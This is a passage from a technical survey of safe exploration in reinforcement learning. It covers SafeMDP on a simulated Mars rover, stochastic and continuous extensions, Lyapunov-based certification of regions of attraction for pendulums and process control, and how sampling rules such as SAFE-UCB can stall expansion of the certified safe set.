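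In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel noted that most exploration algorithms with strong guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other. This is false for a machine that can break or get stuck. They compared getting stuck to skiing into a valley that has no lift. They restricted the learner to policies that let it recover from every state it visits. Their method must solve a large linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) at every time step, which is slow even for small problems.

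Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause presented an algorithm that needs less computation, SafeMDP, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. It combines SafeOpt's certification test with ordinary path-finding.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. For a rover, the states may be the squares of a map and the actions moves to neighbouring squares. SafeMDP requires a finite number of states and a known, deterministic rule, so action a in state s always leads to the state T(s, a). As before, the safety function f is unknown and must be at least h in every state the learner enters. In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues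 drop the assumption that the learner knows where its actions lead. They rely only on Lipschitz continuity, and their guarantee holds with certainty.

Let S be a set of states the learner may already enter, and suppose the learner knows f on S to within ε. SafeMDP's analysis uses three operators.

- **Certified safe:** Rˢᵃᶠᵉ(S) is the expansion operator Rε(S) from the analysis of SafeOpt, applied to states instead of settings.
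- **Reachable in one step:** Rʳᵉᵃᶜʰ(S) = S ∪ {s : s = T(s′, a) for some s′ in S and some action a}.
- **Able to return:** Rʳᵉᵗ(P, S) = S ∪ {s in P : T(s, a) is in S for some action a}, where P is the set of states that pass the safety test.

Applying the return operator once finds the states in P from which one move leads to S. Applying it again to the result finds those two moves away, and repeating it until nothing changes gives every state from which a path inside P leads back to S. A new state is admitted only if it belongs to all three sets. Repeating the whole procedure from the seed set gives the reachable safe set for an MDP, which is never larger than SafeOpt's with the same f, L and ε.

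A reviewer of *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* asked why the learner must be able to return if it is always in a safe state. One reason is that every action available in a safe state may lead to an unsafe one. A rover that can stand still does not have this problem, so it needs the return requirement less for safety than to avoid getting stuck where it can't reach the rest of the map.

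### A round trip that cannot begin

Requiring a learner to be able to return can keep it out of safe areas even when a safe way back exists. For example, suppose there are six cells in two rows, with neighbouring cells 1 unit apart, a threshold of 0 and a slope limit of 1. The table gives the true value of f in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | A: 0.5 | B: 1.2 | C: 1.2 |
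| Lower row | D: 0.5 | E: 1.2 | F: 1.2 |

The rover can drive both ways along each row. It can drop down a ledge from C to F, but the ledge is too steep to climb, and the only way up is a ramp from D to A. All six cells are safe, and the loop A–B–C–F–E–D–A would bring the rover home.

Suppose the upper row is the seed set and the rover has measured it perfectly. The value at B certifies E, and the value at C certifies F. D remains uncertified because A certifies only cells within 0.5 and D is 1 away, while B certifies only cells within 1.2 and D is 1.41 away. F passes the safety test and is one move from C, but it stays excluded because the only way back runs through D. E is excluded for the same reason.

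A single measurement at E would solve the problem, because the value of 1.2 there would certify D. SafeOpt could take that measurement because it can jump to any certified point, but the rover would have to drop into the lower row without proof that it could return. More measurements in the upper row cannot help, so the set stops growing at three of the six cells.

If the rover can cross the ground in both directions, it needs to certify only the next cell, because it can reverse out. On a one-way route, it has to certify the whole way home before the first move. Without the ramp, F would stay excluded even if the learner knew f everywhere.

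### How SafeMDP explores

Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest confidence interval, but only from certified states that the rover can enter and leave safely. It then computes the shortest safe path there, drives the rover along it, takes a measurement and updates the Gaussian process. It stops when the intervals at all expanders are no wider than ε.

Safe paths must connect the seeds to each other in both directions. A single seed is enough if some action leads from it back to itself. Every later set provably has the same property, so the rover can get from any state it may enter to any other.

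The main theorem resembles SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the rover's path is safe, and after a finite number of measurements the rover has certified everything that can be reached with accuracy ε. The limit on the number of measurements has almost the same formula as before, but it doesn't account for the driving between them. The most uncertain expander may be on the far side of the map, and the SafeMDP paper acknowledges that this can lead to long journeys. One of the paper's reviewers warned that the robot might go back and forth between two distant places.

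### A simulated rover beside a crater

The team tested SafeMDP on a digital model of a 120 by 70 metre piece of Mars, at one-metre resolution. The simulated rover could move up, down, left or right, one metre at a time. It started on fairly flat ground near the top centre of the map. The terrain to the right included a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could enter but not leave.

The team based the simulation on the Mars Science Laboratory, a rover that can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. They set the limit at 25 degrees to be cautious, so a move counted as safe if it raised the rover by no more than 0.47 metres. Any downhill move counted as safe, so a rover could drive down the crater wall without breaking the limit and then be unable to get out.

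The Gaussian process modelled the height of the ground, with a prior standard deviation of 10 metres and a length-scale of 14.5 metres. With these settings and the team's kernel, the height change over one metre has a prior standard deviation of about 0.89 metres, nearly twice the permitted climb. The model therefore cannot certify any move until measurements have reduced the uncertainty about the slope.

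The team ran SafeMDP and four alternatives for 525 iterations, or until the first attempt at an unsafe action.

| Method | What it leaves out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Nothing | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
| No expanders | Preference for measurements that could enlarge the set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return requirement | A safe way back | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
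| No safety requirement | The limit on slopes | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | All planning | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The method without a safety requirement checked that it could return, but its motion model treated Mars as flat, so every state seemed to have a way back. A return path is useful only if the learner has also certified the ground along it as safe.

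The method without expanders always measured the most uncertain certified move. After 525 iterations, much of the reachable area was still unexplored because of this choice of measurements, since SafeMDP certified far more with the same number. SafeMDP also left out some safe moves near the crater, which the model would have needed more data to certify.

The comparison shows that each component of SafeMDP matters on this map, but it reveals little about how SafeMDP compares with other algorithms. One reviewer objected that the experiments did not include Moldovan and Abbeel's method or any other serious competitor. Another asked how the team could choose the length-scale and noise level for unknown terrain. According to the paper, the team had to tune such settings to make the rover safe and able to explore well at this resolution, and on a real mission nobody could tune them by letting the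 rover fail.

### The probability budget

The theorem guarantees that the entire journey will be safe with high probability. The SafeMDP paper describes the allowed chance of failure as a "probability budget". Every step beyond the ground already known to be safe uses up part of this budget, so the rover can take less risk at each step on a longer journey.

Suppose the permitted failure probability for a run is 5 per cent, and the learner divides it equally among 525 steps. Each step may then fail with a probability of about 1 in 10,500, so the mean of a Gaussian prediction must be 3.7 standard deviations above the threshold. If each step could fail with a probability of 5 per cent, 1.6 standard deviations would be enough.

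If the height change of a move has a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the rover with the 5 per cent limit per step may attempt a predicted slope of up to about 17 degrees, while the rover with the limit for the whole run may attempt only about 5 degrees. A run ten times longer would raise the required margin from 3.7 to 4.3 standard deviations, so most of the extra caution already applies in a run of moderate length.

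Dividing the budget equally is cruder than the theorem's approach, since many steps cross ground that the rover already knows well and carry almost no risk. In the experiment, the team replaced the theorem's growing multiplier with the fixed β of 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, to aim for safety in each iteration separately. They also certified moves from the Gaussian-process intervals alone and used the slope limit only to find expanders. The safe run is therefore encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

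### Three times as many certified states

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* keeps SafeMDP's reachability and returnability conditions but replaces the Gaussian process with the same kind of local average as CoLSafe, described earlier. For each state, its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores a weighted sum of nearby measurements and the total of their weights. A new measurement changes only the entries for states within the bandwidth, so an update takes the same time however much data the learner has. The time for an exact Gaussian-process update grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

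The paper compares CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, an earlier Gaussian-process method that first explores and then maximises a reward. The comparison uses terrain data from the same part of Mars as SafeMDP's map.

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Exploration time (seconds) | 0.79 | 10.73 |
| Time for the reward phase (seconds) | 35.04 | 75.85 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
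| Mean reward after exploration | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The paper describes the map as a 40 by 40 grid. That is only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so no method could have certified 1,979 different safe cells on it. The paper does not explain how it counted certified states, so the threefold gain is uncertain too.

Tighter confidence bounds probably don't explain the gain. With the paper's settings for the Mars test, CoLSafe-MDP's interval extends 0.35 to each side of the estimate after one measurement near a state, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never extends less than 0.08, the slope limit times the bandwidth. With the same noise level, a Gaussian process's interval would extend at most 0.16 after one measurement at the state itself and 0.05 after ten, even if the baseline's setting of 4.1 means 4.1 standard deviations. Away from measured states, the baseline's short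 length-scale may have made its intervals much wider. But according to the paper, CoLSafe-MDP expands more conservatively and needs more iterations.

The minimum width also permanently excludes some safe ground. The safety limit in the Mars test was a slope of 29 degrees. Because the interval extends at least 0.08 below the estimate, the learner cannot certify evenly sloping ground steeper than about 25 degrees, however much data it collects.

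The baseline's stopping rule is a more likely explanation. The paper used a version of SNO-MDP that stops expanding as soon as the best policy for collecting reward leads into the interior of the certified set. It stopped at 674 states because of this rule, and might have been able to certify many more. CoLSafe-MDP also had the advantage of needing less computation per iteration, so it could run many more iterations in the same time. In a separate test on a 20 by 20 grid, it needed more iterations than the baseline but took less time to discover safe states.

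CoLSafe-MDP also identifies expanders differently. It treats a certified state as an expander if a single action from it leads to a state that is in the optimistic safe set but not yet certified, whether or not a favourable measurement would certify anything new. If it finds no expanders, it measures where uncertainty in the certified set is greatest. The paper did not test the stopping rule, the speed and the expander rule separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

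Unlike SafeMDP's theorem, the analysis of CoLSafe-MDP counts the moves between measurements. Exploration ends after at most D · |𝒮| · N moves, where D is the most moves needed to travel safely between any two states, |𝒮| is the number of states and N is the number of measurements needed near each one. On an open grid of 40 by 40 cells, D is 78, so if ten measurements per state are enough, the bound is about 1.25 million moves. Real runs should be much shorter, because each measurement also counts for neighbouring states. The bound limits how long exploration lasts, but the paper does not prove, as SafeMDP's theorem does, that the certified set will by then have filled the reachable one.

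### When a move can go wrong

So far, every action has led to a known state. A real rover may skid on sand and end up in a square next to the one it was heading for. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP's operators to random moves, assuming the learner knows the probability of each outcome.

With random moves, a planned path no longer proves that the rover can return, because it may slip off the path. Shinde and colleagues therefore look for actions that might bring the rover closer to home and cannot take it outside the certified states. With P and S as before, their single-step return operator is

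r(P, S) = S ∪ {s in P : some action a has Pr(T(s, a) in S) > 0 and Pr(T(s, a) in P) = 1}.

Repeating this step adds states farther from S. But a slip may still land the rover in a state that belongs to P and has no way back. The algorithm therefore removes these states from P and repeats the calculation until there are none left to remove. From every remaining state, the rover will return to S with probability 1, though there is no fixed limit on how long this may take.

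Under the final condition, a new state is admitted only if the rover can reach it by an action whose possible outcomes are all states it can return from.

A dead-end corridor shows how much ground this can exclude. Suppose the corridor is ten cells long and two cells wide, with open ground at one end and craters on all other sides. In one of Shinde and colleagues' experiments, a move had a 35 per cent chance of reaching the intended cell and a 32.5 per cent chance of reaching each of the cells on either side of it. Away from the entrance, every move along the corridor therefore risks a slip into a crater. The rover can safely move only across the corridor, from one row to the other, and each such move may also shift it one column forwards or backwards.

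In the tenth column, even a move across may end in the crater beyond, so the algorithm removes that column. A move across in the ninth column may end in the tenth, so the algorithm removes the ninth column next. The removal continues back to the first column, where the rover can drive straight out onto open ground. If the outcome of every move were certain, the rover could return from all 20 cells.

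If the corridor were one row wider, the rover could use nearly all of it. It could drive along the middle row and step back to the middle after slipping to one side. Only the two corner cells at the far end would stay excluded. Randomness therefore restricts exploration more in narrow passages, which may be the only link to a large safe area.

Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials on eight simulated maps with these slip probabilities. Their algorithm reached the goal every time without entering an unsafe state. They compared it with GoOSE, a goal-directed successor to SafeMDP that assumes each action has a deterministic outcome. GoOSE reached the goal in 35 per cent of the trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65 per cent, even though the team let it check the next intended cell and change its plan.

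### Giving up the guarantee of return

Shinde and colleagues dropped the return requirement for continuous spaces, where a robot's position can be any point, because tracking complicated sets there takes too much computation. The requirement would also be too strict for Gaussian noise, which could in principle carry the robot any distance, so no bounded set would contain every possible outcome. The continuous version still checks that the robot will probably land safely, but the robot can get stuck.

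They tested this version in 425 runs per method. They also tried a variant that reduces the confidence multiplier by 1 per cent whenever the algorithm finds no new target, down to a minimum of 1.45. The last column of the table covers the runs that ended in neither success nor a violation.

| Method | Reached the goal (%) | Entered an unsafe state (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 41.8 | 49.8 | 8.4 |
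| GoOSE, falling multiplier | 48.2 | 51.3 | 0.5 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4 | 6.8 | 22.8 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, falling multiplier | 88.5 | 9.9 | 1.6 |

With a fixed multiplier, almost a quarter of the new method's runs ended in neither success nor a violation. Lowering the multiplier turned most of these into successes but raised the violation rate by 3 percentage points. At the multiplier's minimum of 1.45, a Gaussian prediction that only just passes the test has about a 7 per cent chance of being unsafe. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian-process settings.

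They also applied the method to a robot arm that had to push past objects of unknown weight without tipping them too far. The way back can disappear during a trial, because the objects move and can make a certified path unsafe. The arm reached the far side of the table in 82 per cent of 55 simulated trials and exceeded the tipping limit in 4 per cent. When the team set the algorithm to assume slightly more random motion, no trial exceeded the limit, but the success rate fell to 76 per cent. A real Franka arm then pushed past Pringles cans weighted with rocks and foam in two arrangements, and kept every can within the tipping limit.

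## Certifying a region with a Lyapunov function

SafeMDP proves that a rover can return by finding a path through cells on a map. The state of a pendulum or a drone, such as its angle and speed, varies continuously instead, and the system keeps moving while the computer decides what to do. For such systems, control engineers can prove a safe return with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step. A marble rolling in a bowl with friction loses energy until it rests at the bottom, so we can know where it will end up without calculating its path.

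Here x is the state of the system, a is an action, and f is the rule of motion, so the next state is f(x, a). A policy π chooses the action in each state, and the target is x = 0. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system settles at the target. To be safe, the learner must keep the state inside this region.

A level set V(c) consists of all states where the Lyapunov function v is at most c. If v(x) = x², for example, V(0.25) runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose that one step from any state in V(c) except the target lowers v. The next state then also lies in V(c), so the system can never leave. The values of v keep falling but cannot drop below zero, so they approach a limit. If that limit were positive, the system would come arbitrarily close to a state where v no longer falls, which the assumption rules out. The limit is therefore zero, and the system settles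 at the target.

This argument holds only if v decreases at every state in the level set. Otherwise, the system may move from a state that passes the test to one with a lower v that fails it, and then leave the safe region.

### Testing an uncertain motion

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) applies this test to systems whose motion the learner knows only in part. The controller is fixed, and because time is continuous, the test uses the rate at which v changes. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) adapts the method to discrete time steps and also lets the learner improve the controller. In both papers, the engineer supplies an approximate model of the motion, and a Gaussian process learns the model's error from observed movements.

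For each state and action, the combined model predicts a next state μ(x, a) with a standard deviation σ(x, a). If the true next state lies within βσ of the prediction and Lᵥ is a Lipschitz constant of v, then v(f(x, a)) lies in the interval

v(μ(x, a)) ± Lᵥ · β · σ(x, a).

Let u(x, a) be the upper end. A high v is bad, so the upper end is now the pessimistic bound. A state x passes if u(x, π(x)) < v(x), which means that v falls even in the worst case.

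For example, let the state be a number between −1 and 1, and let the controller be part of the motion. The model predicts that each step takes x to 0.8x. With v = x², the Lipschitz constant on this range is 2. Suppose that the confidence interval for the next state extends 0.2|x|³ to each side, so the model is accurate near the target and less so farther out. The test is then

0.64x² + 2 · 0.2|x|³ < x²,

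which holds for every |x| below 0.9, apart from the target itself. At x = 0.5 the upper bound is 0.21, safely below the current value of 0.25. At 0.9 both sides are 0.81, so the certified region ends there.

If the intervals were twice as wide, the region would end at 0.45. For a system with two state variables, halving the region's extent in every direction would leave a quarter of its area.

The slope limit on v also makes the certified region somewhat smaller. At x = 0.95, the next state can be at most about 0.93, so v is certain to fall. The test still fails there because it is calculated as if v rose at its steepest rate all the way from the prediction to the edge of the interval.

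### The margin between grid points

A computer can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and adds a safety margin for the states in between. Suppose that every state is within τ of a grid point. Let P bound how fast the policy's action changes with the state, and let M bound how fast the next state changes with the current state and action. Between a grid point and a state at distance τ:

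- v itself can differ by Lᵥτ;
- the action can differ by Pτ, so the next state can differ by M(1 + P)τ;
- v at the next state can differ by LᵥM(1 + P)τ.

The margin is the sum of the two differences in v:

m = Lᵥ · (M(1 + P) + 1) · τ.

If every grid point in V(c) satisfies u(x, π(x)) < v(x) − m, then v falls at every state in V(c), with probability at least 1 − δ. The level set V(c) is then a region of attraction.

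Because of the margin m, a state near the target can't pass the test if v(x) is at most m, since v is never negative and neither is a valid upper bound on it. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the engineer already has a controller that works in a small seed set around the target. They exempt each state in this set from the test by giving it an initial upper bound of v(x) − m. Very close to the target that bound is negative, which v can't be, so it is only a bookkeeping device. The safety of the seed states depends on what the engineer knows about the initial controller.

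The seed set must cover every state near the target that fails the test. In the example, the controller is part of the motion, so P is 0, and with M = 1 the margin is 4τ. The table shows which distances from the target pass the test. The uncertainty coefficient is the coefficient of |x|³ in the interval's half-width.

| Uncertainty coefficient | τ | Margin | Distances that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
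| 0.2 | ignored | 0 | up to 0.9 |
| 0.4 | ignored | 0 | up to 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| 0 (motion known exactly) | 0.01 | 0.04 | above 0.33 |

Suppose the seed set ends at 0.2. With τ = 0.01, the states just beyond it fail, so the certified region can't grow. More data would not help, because those states would fail even if the learner knew the motion exactly. With τ = 0.001, the region expands to 0.89 at once, without new measurements.

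The finer grid has 1,001 points instead of 101, which is still easy to handle with one state variable. As on SafeOpt's grids, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that larger systems would need a grid that is fine only where necessary.

### Enlarging the region

The 2017 algorithm repeats three steps. First, it looks for the policy with the largest level set in which every grid point passes the test. Then it works out which states and actions it can safely try. Finally, it takes a measurement and updates the model.

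An exploratory action does not have to lower v. It only has to leave the system inside the certified level set, from which the current policy can bring it back. The algorithm may therefore try action a in state x if x is in V(c) and

u(x, a) ≤ c.

In the example, c is just under 0.81. Suppose the learner could also push the system outwards, and a push at x = 0.3 would take it to 0.6, give or take 0.1. The upper bound on v after the push is 0.36 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.56, which is below c, so the learner may try it even though v would rise from 0.09 to about 0.36. A harder push, to 0.8 give or take 0.1, has a bound of 0.84, which is above c, so the algorithm rules it out.

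These pushes give the learner information about actions that its current policy would never choose. If the learner finds that another action brings the system back from the edge more reliably, a new policy can use that action and the region can grow. The learner is therefore trying to improve the same policy that determines where it may collect data.

Theorem 4 of the 2017 paper extends SafeOpt's guarantee to this setting. It assumes that the model error has an RKHS norm of at most B, that β follows the formula with 4s given earlier, and that the algorithm always measures the most uncertain pair of state and action it may safely try. With probability at least 1 − δ:

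- every certified level set lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy;
- every exploratory action leaves the system inside that region;
- after a finite number of measurements, the algorithm can safely try every pair that an ideal learner could reach if it knew v at the next state to within ε.

The ideal learner has the same seed set, Lyapunov function, grid and slope limits as the real one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the level set will fill the true region of attraction. The theorem also assumes that the learner can drive the system to any state it selects for measurement, which the paper acknowledges is not always possible.

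The limit on the number of measurements resembles SafeOpt's, with additional factors for the number of state variables and for Lᵥ². A steeper v needs more measurements because the interval for v widens in proportion to Lᵥ. The 2016 theorem has the corresponding factor in the numerator, but the 2017 paper puts Lᵥ² in the denominator, which looks like a misprint.

### What stops the level set

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists two practical bottlenecks that these methods share with SafeOpt: they need a safe start, and slope limits, grids and uncertainty bounds make them cautious. Using level sets adds further restrictions.

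A level set has to stop before the first state that fails, so one failing state can block a large area. In SafeOpt, an uncertified setting doesn't prevent the algorithm from using other settings that pass. Suppose the track in the example has a worn patch at x = 0.5, where the learner can't predict the motion well enough to pass the test. The level sets of x² are symmetric about zero, so the certified region must lie strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. The states from −0.9 to −0.5 are still safe, because from any of them the system moves back towards zero without crossing it and never reaches the worn patch.

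A different Lyapunov function would recover most of this region. Let v be x² on the left and 3x² on the right. The level set for c just under 0.75 then runs from about −0.87 to just short of 0.5. This set passes the test if the engineer uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each side. With one constant for both, the steeper right side would make the test too strict on the left.

With more state variables, the shape of the level sets matters even more. Quadratic Lyapunov functions have elliptical level sets, and an ellipse cannot fill a region of attraction with another shape. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (*The Lyapunov Neural Network*, 2018) call this a "shape mismatch" and address it by learning the Lyapunov function. Their neural network always outputs zero at the target and a positive value everywhere else. Their procedure slightly enlarges the certified level set, simulates the motion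 from the states in the added strip, and labels those that end up in the certified set as safe. It then adjusts the network so that its level set includes more of the safe states, and runs the decrease test again before certifying anything.

On a simulated pendulum, the learned level set grew to cover most of the true region of attraction. The level sets of a quadratic function and a sixth-degree polynomial both covered less. The method that produced the polynomial could not account for the motor's torque limit, so it was poorly suited to this system.

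Richards and colleagues can't guarantee that training will converge to the true region. The network may get stuck in a poor shape, and the certified set may shrink from one round to the next. Failures tend to occur near the target, where v is almost flat. The procedure also has to simulate states that are not yet certified. In the experiment, the team used the true equations of motion for this. For a real machine, they propose simulating with the Gaussian process's mean prediction, but still using the confidence bounds to determine what is safe.

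A level set also cannot include a separate safe region. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that v has no flat point except at the target, which keeps every level set in one connected piece around the target. Learning a better shape for v would not change this. A pendulum can hang straight down without harm, but if its motor is too weak to swing it up, that state lies outside the region of attraction of the upright position, so this kind of certificate treats it as unsafe.

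### Two pendulum simulations

In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues simulated a half-metre pendulum that a weak motor had to keep upright. The motor could not right the pendulum once it leaned more than 30 degrees. The engineer's model ignored friction and assumed a mass of 100 grams instead of 150. The seed set covered angles up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second.

The engineer's model alone gave a region of attraction that was too large and included states from which the real pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learning algorithm had certified a region that was inside the true one but clearly smaller. Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the grid margin and say a finer grid would enlarge the region. At that point, computing power limited the region's size more than a lack of data did.

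In the 2017 simulation, the learner also changed the controller, a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The initial controller was too weak because its model again assumed too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than the seed set and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum returned to the upright position much more effectively and never fell during learning.

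This experiment used a practical version of the algorithm that lacks the exploration guarantee of Theorem 4. Finding the policy with the largest level set is intractable, so this version improves the policy by gradient descent and then checks how large a level set it can certify. If the new certified region is smaller, the learner can go back to the previous policy. The search may miss a policy that would enlarge the region.

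Berkenkamp and colleagues say that the practical version keeps its safety guarantee, but they fixed the confidence multiplier at 2. As they note, the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately. Certifying a level set requires the condition to hold at all its states at once, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the experiment. They also replaced the single Lipschitz constant for v with local ones, which sped up exploration without weakening the proof.

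### A certified set that grew by 27.7 per cent

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, followed a certified set through twelve rounds of learning. The engineer knows a linear approximation of the system, and a Gaussian process learns the rest. The certificate uses a quadratic Lyapunov function taken from a standard controller for the linear model. A state passes if some permitted action satisfies

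expected rate of change of v + largest increase that model error could add + λv ≤ 0.

The number λ determines how fast v must fall. In a simulation with two state variables, the set grew by 27.7 per cent and the system stayed within its limits.

| Round | Size of certified set | Prediction error | Test points inside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,993 | 1.113 | 37% |
| 3 | 3,900 | 1.113 | 37% |
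| 4 | 4,958 | 0.233 | 100% |
| 7 | 5,095 | 0.097 | 100% |
| 10 | 5,076 | 0.029 | 100% |
| 12 | 5,098 | 0.029 | 100% |

Almost all the growth came between rounds 3 and 4. The prediction error changed only in rounds 4, 7 and 10, which suggests that the team updated the model every third round. After round 4 the error fell by another 87 per cent but the set grew by less than 3 per cent, so model uncertainty was no longer the main obstacle. The elliptical level sets or the limits on states and actions may have stopped the growth, but the experiment did not test them separately.

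The first three rounds are a poor baseline for measuring growth because the certificate was unreliable. It was based on intervals that should have contained 95 per cent of the test points but contained only 37 per cent. With calibrated intervals, the initial set might have been smaller and the growth larger. Tonini and colleagues warn that underestimated uncertainty can make a certified set too optimistic, and recommend checking the intervals regularly.

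The paper's definition of the region also does not match its proof. The definition includes every state that passes the test, but the proof that the system stays inside relies on the region being a level set. A state can pass the test and still lead to one that fails. The argument does work for the ellipse shown in the paper's plots. The controller may also break the decrease condition, at a penalty, when no permitted action satisfies it. The theorem covers only steps where the condition holds.

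### Faster bounds for predictive control

Tonini and colleagues also simulated three connected water tanks, each of which had to stay between 45 and 87 per cent full. One tank briefly fell to 44.8 per cent without the safety test, but no tank left the permitted range in five rounds with it. An exact Gaussian process took 66.5 seconds to produce its predictions, which was too slow because the controller had to act every second. A common approximation took about 0.03 seconds.

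An approximation can invalidate the certificate, because proven bounds for the exact Gaussian process need not hold for a faster substitute. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, found no existing fast method with error bounds that hold at all states and actions at once, so they derived one. Their method replaces the kernel with a fixed set of sine and cosine waves at evenly spaced frequencies. Its error bound is

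(error from the missing waves) + βσ,

where β also includes a correction for the missing waves. For the squared-exponential kernel, they prove an explicit limit on the first term. Using more waves makes it smaller. The time for a prediction depends on the number of waves and not on the number of measurements, so a learner can keep collecting data without slowing down.

Jagdt and colleagues used these bounds in predictive control, which plans several steps ahead. The system may leave a given safe region during a plan, but the plan must end back inside it under every motion the bounds allow. A backup controller can then keep the system there. On a simulated pendulum, the fast method gained about as much information as an exact Gaussian process. Its computing time hardly changed with the size of the initial data set, so it was faster when there were many measurements.

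Faster bounds remove only one obstacle to expansion. The engineer still has to supply the safe region, the backup controller and an RKHS norm bound. For the experiment, the team estimated the norm from noise-free samples of the model's error, which would be hard to obtain on a real machine. The safe region does not grow in this scheme. Better predictions let the system travel farther outside it, but each plan covered only four steps of 0.05 seconds. In the runs that compared exploration, the team trained the model only once, at the start. Those runs therefore show how informative the safe trajectories were, but not whether the new data would have made longer excursions possible.

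### Exploration without a fixed Lyapunov function

Yang and colleagues, who describe the end of exploration as an equilibrium between the safe zone and the model, certify the zone without a Lyapunov function. For each state and action, their algorithm keeps a list of possible next states. It then computes the largest zone in which every possible next state is allowed and has at least one action that is also in the zone. The zone can have any shape, and the system doesn't have to settle at a target.

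Exploration then shortens the lists. Inside the zone, the learner tries every action and keeps only the next state it observes. Outside the zone, it deletes next states that would violate a slope limit L on the motion. Shorter lists allow a larger zone, where the learner can collect more data and shorten the lists again, until the equilibrium is reached.

Their first test was a simulated object whose position and speed took only whole-number values. The true slope limit was 1.73. The table shows how much of the largest possible safe zone the algorithm found when it assumed other limits.

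| Assumed slope limit | Rounds until expansion ended | Share of the safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the limit by 10 per cent only slowed the expansion, but overestimating it by 16 per cent stopped it almost at once. The coarse grid probably explains part of this abrupt change, as in the SafeOpt example. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high limit and lowering it until the zone expands satisfactorily. But the assumed limit must never fall below the true one, and a larger zone does not show that the lowered limit is still valid.

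In the run with the correct limit, the learner found the whole safe zone even though the lists for states outside it still contained an average of 5.6 wrong next states. It needed only enough information to recognise the safe states, not an exact description of how the system behaves in unsafe ones.

On a simulated pendulum, the algorithm found only 52 per cent of the safe zone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the true equilibrium may be smaller than the full safe zone, or that their algorithm may have stopped before reaching it, because it is too hard to compute exactly how far the lists can be shortened. The share depended heavily on initial knowledge. It fell to 10 per cent when the initial lists allowed errors of up to four grid steps instead of three, and rose to 63 per cent when the team enlarged the area in which the learner knew the motion exactly from the start.

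In a third test, a simulated unicycle had to avoid an obstacle, and the algorithm found 96 per cent of the safe zone. All three tests assumed exact measurements and let the learner start from any state it chose. Even without the restrictions of a level set, Yang and colleagues expect the zone to grow outwards from its boundary, so a learner would probably have to restart inside any separate safe region to explore it.

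## Which safe point to sample next

A learner can stop expanding its certified safe set because it keeps measuring the wrong points, even when its assumptions would let it certify more points. Some sampling rules sample the edge of the set too rarely, and others sample it too often.

### When the edge looks unpromising

SAFE-UCB, the variant of GP-UCB that Sui and colleagues compared with SafeOpt, always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. This choice doesn't depend on whether the measurement could enlarge the safe set, so growth occurs only if the chosen setting happens to be near the set's edge.

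For example, suppose six settings lie in a row and one function, f, measures both safety and performance. The safety threshold is 0, setting 1 is the seed, and f can change by at most 0.5 from one setting to the next.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

To certify a setting, the learner needs a lower bound of at least 0.5 at the previous setting. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the confidence multiplier is 2. For simplicity, treat the settings as uncorrelated and suppose every measurement happens to return the true value.

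An untried setting has an upper bound of 2, so SAFE-UCB tries settings 1, 2 and 3 as soon as each is certified. The trial at setting 3 gives an interval from about 0.4 to 0.8. Five trials there would raise the lower bound above 0.5 and certify setting 4. But SAFE-UCB repeats setting 1 forever, because the upper bound there is 1.19 and stays above the true value of 1.0, while the upper bound at setting 3 is only 0.79. It therefore never finds setting 6, which is almost twice as good as setting 1. If the multiplier rose over time, SAFE-UCB would eventually return to setting 3, but only after the multiplier had more than doubled.

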